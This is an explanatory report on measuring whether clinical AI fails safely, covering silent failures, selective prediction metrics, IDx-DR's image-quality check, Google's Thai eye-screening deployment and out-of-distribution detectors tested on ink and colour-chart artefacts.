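# Testing whether clinical AI fails safely on unseen attacks and unusual inputs

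## What it means for clinical AI to fail safely, and how that is measured

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that applies a statistical model fitted to past patients' data to a new patient. Some products mark suspicious areas on X-rays. Others estimate a hospital patient's risk of sepsis or draft consultation notes. Developers usually report how accurate a model is on patients much like those in its training data. In daily use, the software also receives inputs that nobody tested, such as a photograph from a new camera, data from a patient with a rare disease, or occasionally a file that someone has altered to cause an error.

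A clinical AI system *fails safely* if, when it cannot answer correctly, it withholds its output and displays a notice that it has done so, and the case then passes to a person or procedure in time to prevent harm. A *silent failure* is a wrong output with no warning that it may be wrong. To tell the two apart, a tester has to record what the system withheld and what people did next, as well as count the correct answers.

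### One X-ray, four possible outcomes

Lunit INSIGHT is a commercial program that searches chest X-rays for signs of disease such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. It scores each suspected finding from 0 to 100 and marks the location of any that scores above 15. The manufacturer developed it on adults and intended it for patients aged 19 and over. Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, ran it on 2,273 chest X-rays of children at one South Korean hospital, and it returned a result for every X-ray.

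The program correctly marked pneumonia in a 17-month-old boy with a score of 91. In a 4-month-old girl whose X-ray showed nothing remarkable, it marked the thymus, a gland that is naturally large in infants, as a lung lesion with a score of 88. The second result is a silent failure, because the scores are too close for a doctor to detect the error from them. The program also failed silently when it reported nothing on 85 X-rays in which the radiologist found disease. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* had the same complaint about such products in general: "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

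Shin and colleagues do not describe the other two outcomes, but both are easy to construct. An *input check*, software that decides before a result appears whether an input is fit for the model, could read the girl's age from the image file and stop the analysis. The doctor would then see a *withheld output*. The program could instead mark the thymus and print beside it that nobody has validated the result in infants, which would be a wrong output with a warning. However, the age check would also have suppressed the correct finding in the boy.

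### Whether anyone acts on a warning

Doctors who check an X-ray themselves often fail to overrule a wrong AI result. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists reading chest X-rays for lung cancer had a false-negative rate of 2.7% without AI, and of 20.7% to 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. Experience offers only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI in that experiment was a simulation that erred on 12 of 40 images after ten correct ones had built up trust, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a real clinic.

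Warnings seem to help a little. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 pharmacists check images of filled pill bottles using software that sometimes approved the wrong drug. Pharmacists who saw how uncertain the software was caught 25 of 30 such errors (83.3%), and those who saw only its verdict caught 23 of 30 (76.7%). Each pharmacist met only two of these errors, so the difference is just two catches. The uncertainty display also made pharmacists reject more correctly filled bottles.

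Outside experiments, clinicians receive large numbers of warnings. At two Saudi hospitals, they overrode 95% of about 4.4 million medication alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out that overriding can become a habit, which leads clinicians to miss true alerts as well. Testers should therefore count wrong outputs that carry a warning separately, and measure how often users who see the warning correct the result.

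### Who receives a withheld case

When the software withholds a result, someone else has to take over the case. If the notice arrives at 2 a.m. in a list that nobody opens until morning, an infant with pneumonia is no better off than before. For this reason, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, argue that the whole clinical process has to be robust, and they borrow a scoring method from radiotherapy to check it. A team rates each possible failure from 1 to 10 on how often it occurs (*O*), how severe it is (*S*) and how likely it is to go unnoticed (*D*), then multiplies the three ratings. In their worked example, a hardware breakdown, which may delay treatment but which everyone notices, scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. A model that gives faulty predictions scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, mostly because the fault is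 likely to go unnoticed.

These ratings are expert guesses, and one looks optimistic. Mercolli and colleagues give an unsuitable input a *D* of only 3 because they expect the output to look wrong. But a score of 88 on a healthy thymus does not look wrong to a doctor who seldom sees infants' X-rays.

Withholding an output can change what the recipient does, even when the case arrives in time. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which may come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or several of these together. On the questions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong prediction. When they instead saw a message that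 the model had deferred to them, accuracy only partly recovered, and they left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed. This happened even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction was no evidence either way. The experiment also favored withholding, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, which no real input check can do.

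How well people judge a case can also depend on what they are told when the AI defers to them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used wildlife-conservation data, people judged best when they learned that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction.

### Three ways an input can go wrong

An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is one that the training data did not represent and that involves no attacker, such as a child's X-ray sent to a model trained on adults. Such gaps in training data are common. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* reports that children account for from under 1% to about 3% of the images in four large public chest X-ray collections.

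*Distribution shift* is a change in the overall stream of inputs or patients between development and use. For example, a hospital might open a children's ward, so that a third of its X-rays now come from children. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, sort shifts by origin: damage to the images, a new site with different scanners and protocols, or disease variants absent from the development data. Because a shift is a change in the whole stream, it may not be apparent from a single image. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes an alarm that goes off when the share of inputs the model accepts falls outside the range expected for familiar data.

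An *adversarial input* is one that someone has made or altered to cause a wrong output, for instance by changing pixels so slightly that a person hardly sees it. Mercolli and colleagues want the manufacturer to write down a *threat model* before testing against such inputs, stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

Which failures a tester can average over depends on whether unusual inputs come from ordinary patients or from an attacker. A hospital can count the children it X-rays and weight the model's failures on their images accordingly. An attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail, so an error that random sampling would find once in a million images may occur on the first attempt.

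### Why accuracy on ordinary cases says little

Developers normally measure accuracy on a held-out sample, which is data they set aside before training. It contains the same kinds of patients as the training data, in about the same proportions, so if the training data includes almost no children, the sample will include almost none either. It also contains no attacks and no images from scanners bought after the data was collected.

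*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* describes models trained to recognise an enlarged heart on four collections of adult X-rays. The models showed no consistent age bias on healthy adults whose X-rays were not used in training. On healthy children under 11, false alarms rose steadily as age fell, whichever collection the model was trained on.

A children's hospital that chooses between AI products by their accuracy on adults may pick the one that does worse on children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* cites a comparison of two programs that look for lung nodules on CT scans. On adults, the first program found 95.5% of the nodules and the second found 83.9%, at the same rate of false alarms. On children, the first found 53.1% and the second found 68.4%.

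Averages are misleading in the same way within an unusual group. Shin and colleagues tested a program that was right on 87.5% of all the X-rays. But when they left enlarged hearts out of the count, children aged two or younger made up 81.5% of the wrong results.

### Four rates and how to compute them

Suppose that a system gives every input a score *g* for how far its output deserves trust, and shows the output only if *g* reaches a threshold *τ*. Let *e* be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, whether or not anyone sees it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system by two quantities. *Coverage* is the share of inputs for which the system gives an output, and *selective risk* is the share of wrong outputs among the outputs given:

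$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[g_i\ge\tau]\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\sum_{i} e_i\,\mathbb{1}[g_i\ge\tau]}{\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[g_i\ge\tau]}$$

Safe failure needs two more rates, one for the set *A* of abnormal inputs and one for the set *B* of ordinary inputs. ("Abnormal" refers here to the input and has nothing to do with the patient's health.)

$$\text{silent-failure rate}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A} e_i\,\mathbb{1}[g_i\ge\tau]\qquad \text{needless withholding}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}(1-e_i)\,\mathbb{1}[g_i<\tau]$$

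The silent-failure formula assumes that the system shows no warnings. If the system does show warnings, the sum excludes wrong outputs that carry one. To compute needless withholding, the tester must look at the answers the system hid. If nobody saved those answers, the share of all ordinary inputs for which the system withheld an answer gives an upper limit on needless withholding.

The invented counts below describe 900 adults, who are the ordinary inputs, and 100 children, who are the abnormal ones.

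| Threshold | Patients | Shown, right | Shown, wrong | Withheld, would be right | Withheld, would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 900 adults | 820 | 30 | 35 | 15 |
| 50 | 100 children | 24 | 16 | 46 | 14 |
| 70 | 900 adults | 730 | 20 | 125 | 25 |
| 70 | 100 children | 8 | 6 | 62 | 24 |

At a threshold of 50, the system shows 820 + 30 + 24 + 16 = 890 results, so coverage is 89.0%. Of these, 46 are wrong, so the selective risk is 46/890 = 5.2%. The silent-failure rate among children is 16/100 = 16%, and the rate of needless withholding among adults is 35/900 = 3.9%.

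Raising the threshold to 70 lowers silent failures among children to 6% and selective risk to 3.4%. Coverage falls to 76.4%, and needless withholding rises to 13.9%. The hospital avoids 20 silent failures but loses 106 correct results, 90 of them in adults. Its doctors receive 236 withheld X-rays instead of 110. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on whether anyone has time to read the additional 126.

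Selective risk alone would hide the high error rate in children. At a threshold of 50, 16 of the 40 results shown for children are wrong (40%), but the pooled figure is only 5.2% because adults outnumber them. If the test included ten children instead of a hundred, with the same proportions of shown and wrong results, the pooled figure would drop to 3.7% with no change in the system. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) divides silent failures by all inputs instead of accepted ones and calls the result the generalized risk. This corrects for withheld cases but still depends on the mix of patients. The silent-failure rate has to be calculated from the abnormal inputs alone, and it has to be reported alongside the rate of needless withholding, because a system that withholds everything never fails silently.

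### What "unseen" has to mean

A test on unusual inputs is fair only if nothing being tested has already been adjusted to them. The inputs must not appear in the training data, must not have been used to develop the defence (the input check or whatever else should catch the problem), and must not have been seen by the person who set the threshold.

New files of a familiar kind do not count as unusual inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose thresholds using about 5,000 small photographs of everyday objects and tested them on about 5,000 others. With a target error rate of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of the test photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong. Using separate photographs meant the thresholds were not tested on the data used to choose them, but both sets came from the same collection, and the mathematical guarantee covers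 only inputs drawn from the same source.

Bungert and colleagues show that risk can depend heavily on what is new about the images. They trained models to tell malignant from benign skin lesions and computed the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. It was 0.54% on familiar lesions, 0.80% on images from hospitals left out of training, and 49.3% on types of lesion left out of training. They tried nine ways of scoring confidence, and none brought that last figure below 45%. Testing only on new hospitals would have missed this failure. Traub and colleagues later criticised this average for giving too much weight to confident errors, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but the weighting is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

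Choosing a threshold on the test data is a less obvious form of leakage. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, tested Lunit INSIGHT on 958 children aged 2 to 14 and found that a cut-off of 44.5 suited them better than the adult value of 15. Specificity, the share of healthy children whom the program cleared, rose from 82.3% to 92.4%, while sensitivity, the share of sick children whom it flagged, fell from 87.5% to 80.0%. The team chose and tested the new cut-off on the same children, so its performance on other children remains unknown. Shin and colleagues' best accuracy, 96.9%, has a similar problem because they excluded the youngest children after seeing that most errors occurred in that group. Their radiologist had also seen the program's results before deciding the correct answers.

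An *unseen attack*, like a new kind of lesion, is one that nobody used to build or tune the system or its defences. An *adaptive attack* is one that someone designs with knowledge of the defence. A system may withstand either kind and fail against the other.

### Which disturbances researchers test

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) covers 274 publications up to March 2023. It groups 526 combinations of medical specialty, model, data and kind of robustness from these publications into eight concepts. Altered or noisy inputs were the most common, at 27% of the combinations, and imbalanced data (too few examples of one outcome) was the least common, at 3%. The other six are missing data, errors in the training labels, the choice of features, the choice and training of the model, new populations or settings, and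 adversarial attacks.

Studies of images often tested attacks and wrong labels, while studies of clinical records tested missing values. Researchers tried attacks only on deep-learning models, mostly those that read images, and only one study attacked clinical notes. Balendran and colleagues remark that people who develop or validate models usually make these attacks, so clinicians do not meet them in practice. That may explain why so few studies tested attacks, but it is weak evidence about what happens once somebody has a motive to attack. The count of attack studies is also low because the review left out papers that only proposed a new attack.

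Large general-purpose models are almost absent from the review. When the reviewers searched again in October 2024, they found two eligible studies of such models, both too late for inclusion. All eight concepts concern whether a model keeps giving good answers in difficult conditions, and none covers what the system does when it has no good answer. This omission is partly due to the search terms, which included "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", while researchers who study withholding answers tend to write about "selective classification" or "out-of-distribution detection".

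## An eye-screening system that refuses unreadable photographs

IDx-DR is a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels and can cause blindness. Digital Diagnostics now sells it as LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018 as the first *autonomous* diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, meaning that no clinician has to read the photographs or confirm the result. The software therefore has to detect when a photograph is too dark or blurred to judge. It does this with an input check, an image-quality algorithm that runs before the diagnostic algorithm.

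### From the camera to a result or a referral

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the procedure that clinic staff followed:

1. The operator photographs each eye twice with a Topcon NW400 retinal camera. One picture centres on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
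2. Within seconds, the quality algorithm checks whether the four photographs show the right area of the retina and whether focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. If not, it reports whether the field of view or the image quality is at fault, and the operator tries again.
3. After three failed attempts, the operator gives eye drops that widen the pupils, waits up to 30 minutes, and makes up to three more attempts.
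4. Photographs that pass go to the diagnostic algorithm. Separate detectors search for early signs of retinopathy such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A further algorithm combines their findings into one of two answers: more than mild retinopathy detected, or not detected.
5. If the last attempt also fails, the system withholds a diagnosis and reports "insufficient quality".

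The system accepted the first set of photographs for about 65% of participants, and another 12% succeeded after one or two retakes. The remaining 24% needed the drops, and most of them succeeded on the first attempt afterward. Without retakes or drops, the system would have withheld a result from more than a third of participants.

According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), clinics should immediately retest or refer any patient who gets no result. If the pupils were already wide, the patient should see an eye specialist, because a cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy may have made the photograph unreadable.

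### What the trial measured

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices in the United States enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The staff who operated the system had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. During the same visit, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures with another camera and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those pictures by majority vote without seeing the software's output. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

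The centre graded 852 participants, and IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of them, a coverage of 96.1%, which Abràmoff and colleagues call imageability. The system flagged 173 of the 198 participants who had more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). Partway through, the trial began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough participants with disease. The main reported figures are a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%), which come from a statistical model that adjusts specificity for this recruitment.

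These results comfortably ruled out true values as low as the trial plan's minimums of 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity. The company had also discussed a sensitivity goal of 85% with the FDA. The estimated sensitivity exceeds that goal, but the interval includes values a few points below it.

The system failed silently for the 25 participants whose disease it missed. It flagged all 16 participants with the most advanced form of retinopathy, but missed 3 of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

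### Counting the patients who got no result

The published sensitivity and specificity exclude the 33 participants whose photographs never passed the quality check. Ten of them (30%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of those who got a result, but 33 people are too few to show whether people with unreadable photographs have the disease more often.

A tester can account for these patients in three ways. Leaving them out shows how accurate the system is when it gives a result. Counting them as positive describes a clinic that refers them all to a specialist. Counting them as errors shows how often the system itself gives a patient the right answer. The right-hand half of the table repeats the calculation for a hypothetical clinic where the system withholds a result from 20% of patients with disease and 20% of those without, and is as accurate as before on the rest.

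| Patients without a result | Sensitivity in the trial | Specificity in the trial | Sensitivity, 20% withheld | Specificity, 20% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Counted as positive | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% | 89.9% | 71.6% |
| Counted as errors | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% | 69.9% | 71.6% |

At the trial's low rate of withholding, the choice of how to count patients without a result changes each figure by a few points. At a rate of 20%, sensitivity is either 90% or 70%, depending only on what the tester assumes about those patients. The first row is the same for both clinics, so a report that gives only those figures does not show the difference between them. Counting patients without a result as positive can also mislead, because sensitivity then rises as the system refuses more people.

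The FDA summary gives the number of participants without a result as 33 in one place and 38 in another. Using 38 lowers specificity in the two lower rows of the trial columns to 85.7% and doesn't change sensitivity.

Whether patients keep their appointments determines which row is closest to the truth. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025), a review, found that AI screening raises attendance at referral appointments. But the studies it covers lacked data on ungradable images, so the benefit may not extend to people who leave the clinic without a result.

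### What the special controls ask about image quality

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new device type, retinal diagnostic software, and attached *special controls*, which later products of the same type must also meet. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists them. The manufacturer must document how the camera affects performance and set minimum specifications for it. Clinical data must show how much results vary with the user and the camera. The manufacturer must also provide training in taking good photographs and test how it affects users' performance. The label must include instructions for getting a good image and warnings about what spoils one.

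IDx met the training requirement by testing operators new to the work against a pass mark. They had to capture four usable photographs from at least 80% of the people who completed the procedure, and in the trial they did so for 96%.

To measure variation between users and cameras, the company had three operators take 240 sets of photographs on two cameras, ten sets for each of 24 of the participants. The summary reports 99.6% agreement between results, but this covers only the 235 sets that passed the quality check. The other five sets all came from one person, whose remaining five sets passed, so whether that person got a result varied between attempts. The agreement figure leaves out this variation, just as the sensitivity figure leaves out the 33 participants.

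The controls do not require the software to check image quality itself, and they set no minimum share of patients who must get a result. Sensitivity and specificity have to cover "the range of available device outcomes", which might include "insufficient quality", but the controls do not specify how to count that result.

The camera requirements matter when the hardware changes. Innolitics' *K213037* (2022) lists a minimum resolution of 22 pixels per degree of view for version 2.3 of the software, which the FDA cleared in 2022. A newer product, LumineticsGo, works with a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. LumineticsGo uses essentially the same quality check as the original, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024). The company ran a new trial at eight practices in 2023, which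 was sensible because a check that works on one camera's pictures may be too strict or too lenient on another's.

### A fifth of the photographs refused in Thailand

Google's deployment in Thailand shows how a quality check works in ordinary clinics. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their eye photographs. Google supplied 11 clinics with its own deep-learning system, which could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed the nurses who used it.

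MIT Technology Review (2020) reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that Google's eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse anything below a quality threshold. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and many images were blurred or partly dark.

Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses grew frustrated, especially when they could see no disease in a rejected picture and thought the referral unnecessary. They sometimes spent time retaking the photograph or editing it. Editing is also a safety problem, because brightening a dark picture until it passes does not restore detail the camera missed. Slow internet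 connections added to the delays. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

Beede and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a tension between the image quality the model requires and the quality that clinics with few resources can produce. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of its patients each year, or 2.7 million people. If a fifth of them got no result and went to a specialist, each of the 200 specialists would see roughly 2,700 extra patients a year. The 80% pass mark that IDx set for its operators would have allowed a similar share of patients to go without a result.

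During the study, the researchers changed what happened after the system rejected a photograph. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the ungradable photographs alongside the patient's medical records, which replaced automatic referral. This spared some patients a needless journey, and a person still took over the case. It also used up specialists' time, which the country was short of, and the specialists must have found some photographs unreadable too.

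### How often photographs are unreadable elsewhere

Recent studies of deployed systems report very different rates of unreadable images. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, found that between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports 4 unreadable images out of 1,996, all because of cataracts. That study tested another program, EyeArt, with the same camera model that IDx-DR uses and kept the lighting identical throughout. Differences in lighting, cameras and patients probably explain part of the range. Six of the studies in the review name cataracts or other clouding of the eye as an obstacle.

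Some patients get no result because photographs are missing. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) ran IDx-DR on patients from routine screening, and the program could not analyze 7.8% of them for this reason. That figure excludes rejections for poor quality. IDx-DR needs two pictures of each eye, so a person with only one eye cannot get a result. A competing program, RetCAD, accepts one to eight pictures per eye and could not analyze 5.7% of patients for the same reason.

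The rejection rate also depends on who judges the picture. In one study in the review, the AI called 36% of images ungradable and the ophthalmologist only 16%. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) found the opposite at a health centre in India. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, 21 of them with cataracts, but the AI accepted 46 of those 50, which kept its rejection rate under 1%. A low rejection rate is therefore a good sign only if human graders agree that the accepted pictures are readable.

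Many publications do not allow this comparison. One scoping review of AI screening in poorer countries found about 31 studies that excluded ungradable images from their results. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), from Liberia, likewise evaluates its system among participants with gradable images. A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reports that 31.5% of 7,651 patients were referred, but this figure combines referrals for retinopathy, ungradable images and poor eyesight. A hospital planning its own service could not use that figure to work out how many patients would leave without a diagnosis.

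### Sharp photographs of the wrong thing

A quality check looks for blur, darkness and bad framing. A well-lit, sharply focused photograph of a disease the software cannot identify has none of these faults, so it passes to the diagnostic algorithm, which can only report diabetic retinopathy as detected or not detected.

The IDx-DR trial happened to include some patients with signs of eye diseases that the system was not built to detect. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. Another 26 had yellow deposits or thinning of the kind seen in age-related macular degeneration, and it did not flag 13. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma, and they stress that the trial was not designed to measure this. "Not detected" is a correct result for a patient without retinopathy, but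 it can cause harm if the patient takes it to mean that their eyes are healthy. The special controls therefore require a warning that the device does not screen for other diseases. For some of the patients the system did flag, a referral for retinopathy may have led a specialist to find another disease. The published counts do not show how many of the flagged patients also had retinopathy.

The trial included few such eyes because it excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and people with a known blockage of a retinal vein, radiation damage to the retina, or previous laser treatment or surgery. Outside a trial, some of these people will be photographed anyway, perhaps because nobody asked about past surgery.

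IDx-DR gave more false alarms in people under 65, probably because younger retinas have a shiny inner surface that the software can mistake for fatty deposits. Lunit INSIGHT made a similar mistake with the infant's thymus. False alarms can also increase when patients differ in other ways from those in the training data. *Barriers and Enablers* describes an Australian project whose AI was trained on images of Chinese patients and gave more false alarms in Aboriginal patients than in other Australians.

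It is less clear what IDx-DR does with a photograph of something other than a retina. The label instructs users not to submit pictures of other tissues or objects, which leaves the responsibility with the operator. The quality algorithm checks for a valid retinal area, so it may well reject a photograph of a hand, but neither the trial nor the FDA summary reports a result for such images. A tester could easily find out by submitting sharp photographs of hands, skin and animal eyes, together with retinas that show vein blockages or old laser scars, and counting how many get a diagnosis. Vein blockages are the harder case because they appear on a valid retina. Stopping them requires a different input check that compares each new image with the model's training images.

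## Detectors of unusual images tested on changes they had not met

An *OOD detector* is an input check that might stop a sharp photograph of a blocked retinal vein. Its score *g* is meant to be high for images that resemble the diagnostic model's training data, and the system withholds its answer if *g* is below the threshold *τ*.

Developers usually build the detector without unusual images and use them only for testing, because nobody can list in advance everything a clinic will photograph. They fit the score to the training images, then set the threshold using other ordinary images, for example at the score that 95% of them reach.

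### Three ways to score an image

The simplest score is the diagnostic model's own confidence. The last layer of a classifier computes a number $z_c$ for each class *c*, such as benign or malignant, and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The score is the highest of them:

$$g_{\text{prob}}(x)=\max_c \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}$$

Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 on the training images. Nothing in the training stops the model from giving an unfamiliar image 99% for one class, even though such an image should match no class strongly and its probability should be spread over several. The formula also has no option for "none of these".

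Other detectors ignore the answer and use the model's *features*, the list of numbers *f(x)* that an internal layer computes from the image. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far this list lies from the training average *μ*, after allowing for how much the features normally vary. The matrix Σ records that variation:

$$g_{\text{Mah}}(x)=-\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}$$

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1 across the training images. An image 10 units from the average on the first feature has a distance of 10/10 = 1, while an image only 3 units from the average on the second has a distance of 3/1 = 3, so the detector rates the second image as more unusual. This is sensible because a large departure means little where ordinary images already differ a lot, but it also means that a real oddity in a widely varying feature adds little to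 the distance. Many versions compute a separate average for each class and use the distance to the nearest one.

A *nearest-neighbour* score does without averages. It measures the distance from the new image's features to those of the *k*-th closest training image, $x_{(k)}$:

$$g_{\text{NN}}(x)=-\lVert f(x)-f(x_{(k)})\rVert$$

This suits training images that form several irregular clusters, but the device has to store the features of its training images.

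*Reconstruction error* needs a separate model, which developers train to rebuild ordinary images from compressed or noisy copies. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version of an image with *P* pixels, the score is

$$g_{\text{rec}}(x)=-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2$$

A model trained only to rebuild images of clean skin should rebuild a pen mark badly, which raises the error. The method fails if the model rebuilds the mark well.

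### Ten unusual images among 10,000

Researchers usually report two measures. *AUROC* is the probability that the system scores a random unusual image as less trustworthy than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *FPR95* is the share of unusual images that the system accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", because accepting an image counts as a positive result.

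Suppose a clinic photographs 10,000 patients, 10 of whom have something absent from the model's training data, and uses a detector with an FPR95 of 40%. The detector withholds 5% of the 9,990 ordinary images, or about 500. It also withholds 6 of the 10 unusual images and lets the other 4 pass. Reviewers must then check about 506 images to find 6 unusual ones, or roughly 83 ordinary images for each unusual one. With that workload, they may start to dismiss the detector's warnings without checking the images properly, as clinicians do with medication alerts.

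Neither measure depends on how rare unusual images are, so neither indicates this workload. A clinic could lower the threshold until it withheld only 100 ordinary images, but then more than 4 unusual ones would probably pass. FPR95 does not show how many more, so a test report needs to include the result at the threshold the device will use.

### Pen marks in different colours

Some clinical photographs of skin contain pen marks or a printed colour chart, with no record of them in the file's metadata. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors catch such objects equally well in every colour. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

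The team trained models to tell malignant from benign lesions on 25,266 photographs from ISIC, a public collection, after removing every image with ink, a ruler or a chart. The test set contained 6,316 clean photographs, 2,358 with ink and 8,964 with charts. The analysis kept only charts that covered less than 10% of the picture. The researchers labelled each ink mark and chart by colour and measured how far that colour was from the reddish brown of the average lesion. They counted red ink and red, orange or yellow charts as similar to the lesion. They counted purple, black or green ink and blue, green, black or grey charts as dissimilar.

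They compared 40 detectors at 3,795 settings in all and retrained the diagnostic model 25 times with different random starts. To isolate the effect of colour, they digitally recoloured the charts, turning the similar ones black and the dissimilar ones lesion-coloured. The table gives the AUROC for three of the scores described above.

| Score | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | The same charts turned black | Dissimilar charts | The same charts turned lesion-coloured |
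|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.770 | 0.636 | 0.967 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.961 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.913 | 0.859 | 0.906 | 0.890 |
| Highest class probability | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.575 | 0.553 | 0.554 | 0.617 |

Most detectors did worse on dissimilar colours, although stranger images might be expected to be easier to spot. Across ink and charts, AUROC fell by an average of 0.071 for detectors based on features and 0.015 for those based mainly on the model's output. At a threshold that accepted 80% of clean photographs, the nearest-neighbour detector also accepted 24% of the photographs with red ink and 57% of those with other ink. Only one method, which scores reconstruction error with an image-generating model, showed no loss on ink, charts or recoloured charts.

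Anthony and colleagues explain the loss by the way feature-based scores discount directions in which the training images vary widely. They found that changes in ink colour shift a photograph's features mostly along these directions. A Mahalanobis distance divides by the variation in each direction, so a large change of colour adds little to the distance. The match between colour and widely varying directions was moderate (a rank correlation of 0.47), so this probably explains only part of the loss.

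A chest X-ray experiment tests the role of the lesion's colour more directly, because it changes the feature the model was trained to examine and keeps the foreign object the same. The researchers trained models to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright on an X-ray, and added small squares to the test images. AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% as the squares went from bright to dark. When the researchers darkened the heart in all the training images, AUROC instead fell by 4.28% as the squares went from dark to bright.

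It is therefore well supported that the effect exists, but its size is less certain. The paper's most striking figure, a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black, rests on only 22 photographs with red ink alone. Retraining the model 25 times showed that the gap was not an accident of one model, but the number of photographs stayed the same. Recolouring the charts, which used far more images, usually moved AUROC by only a few hundredths. The nearest-neighbour detector also got slightly worse when dissimilar charts were given the lesion's colour, although the explanation predicts an improvement. The study also included industrial photographs, but its metal-nut test had eight images per colour, and the two colours were almost equally different from the nut's.

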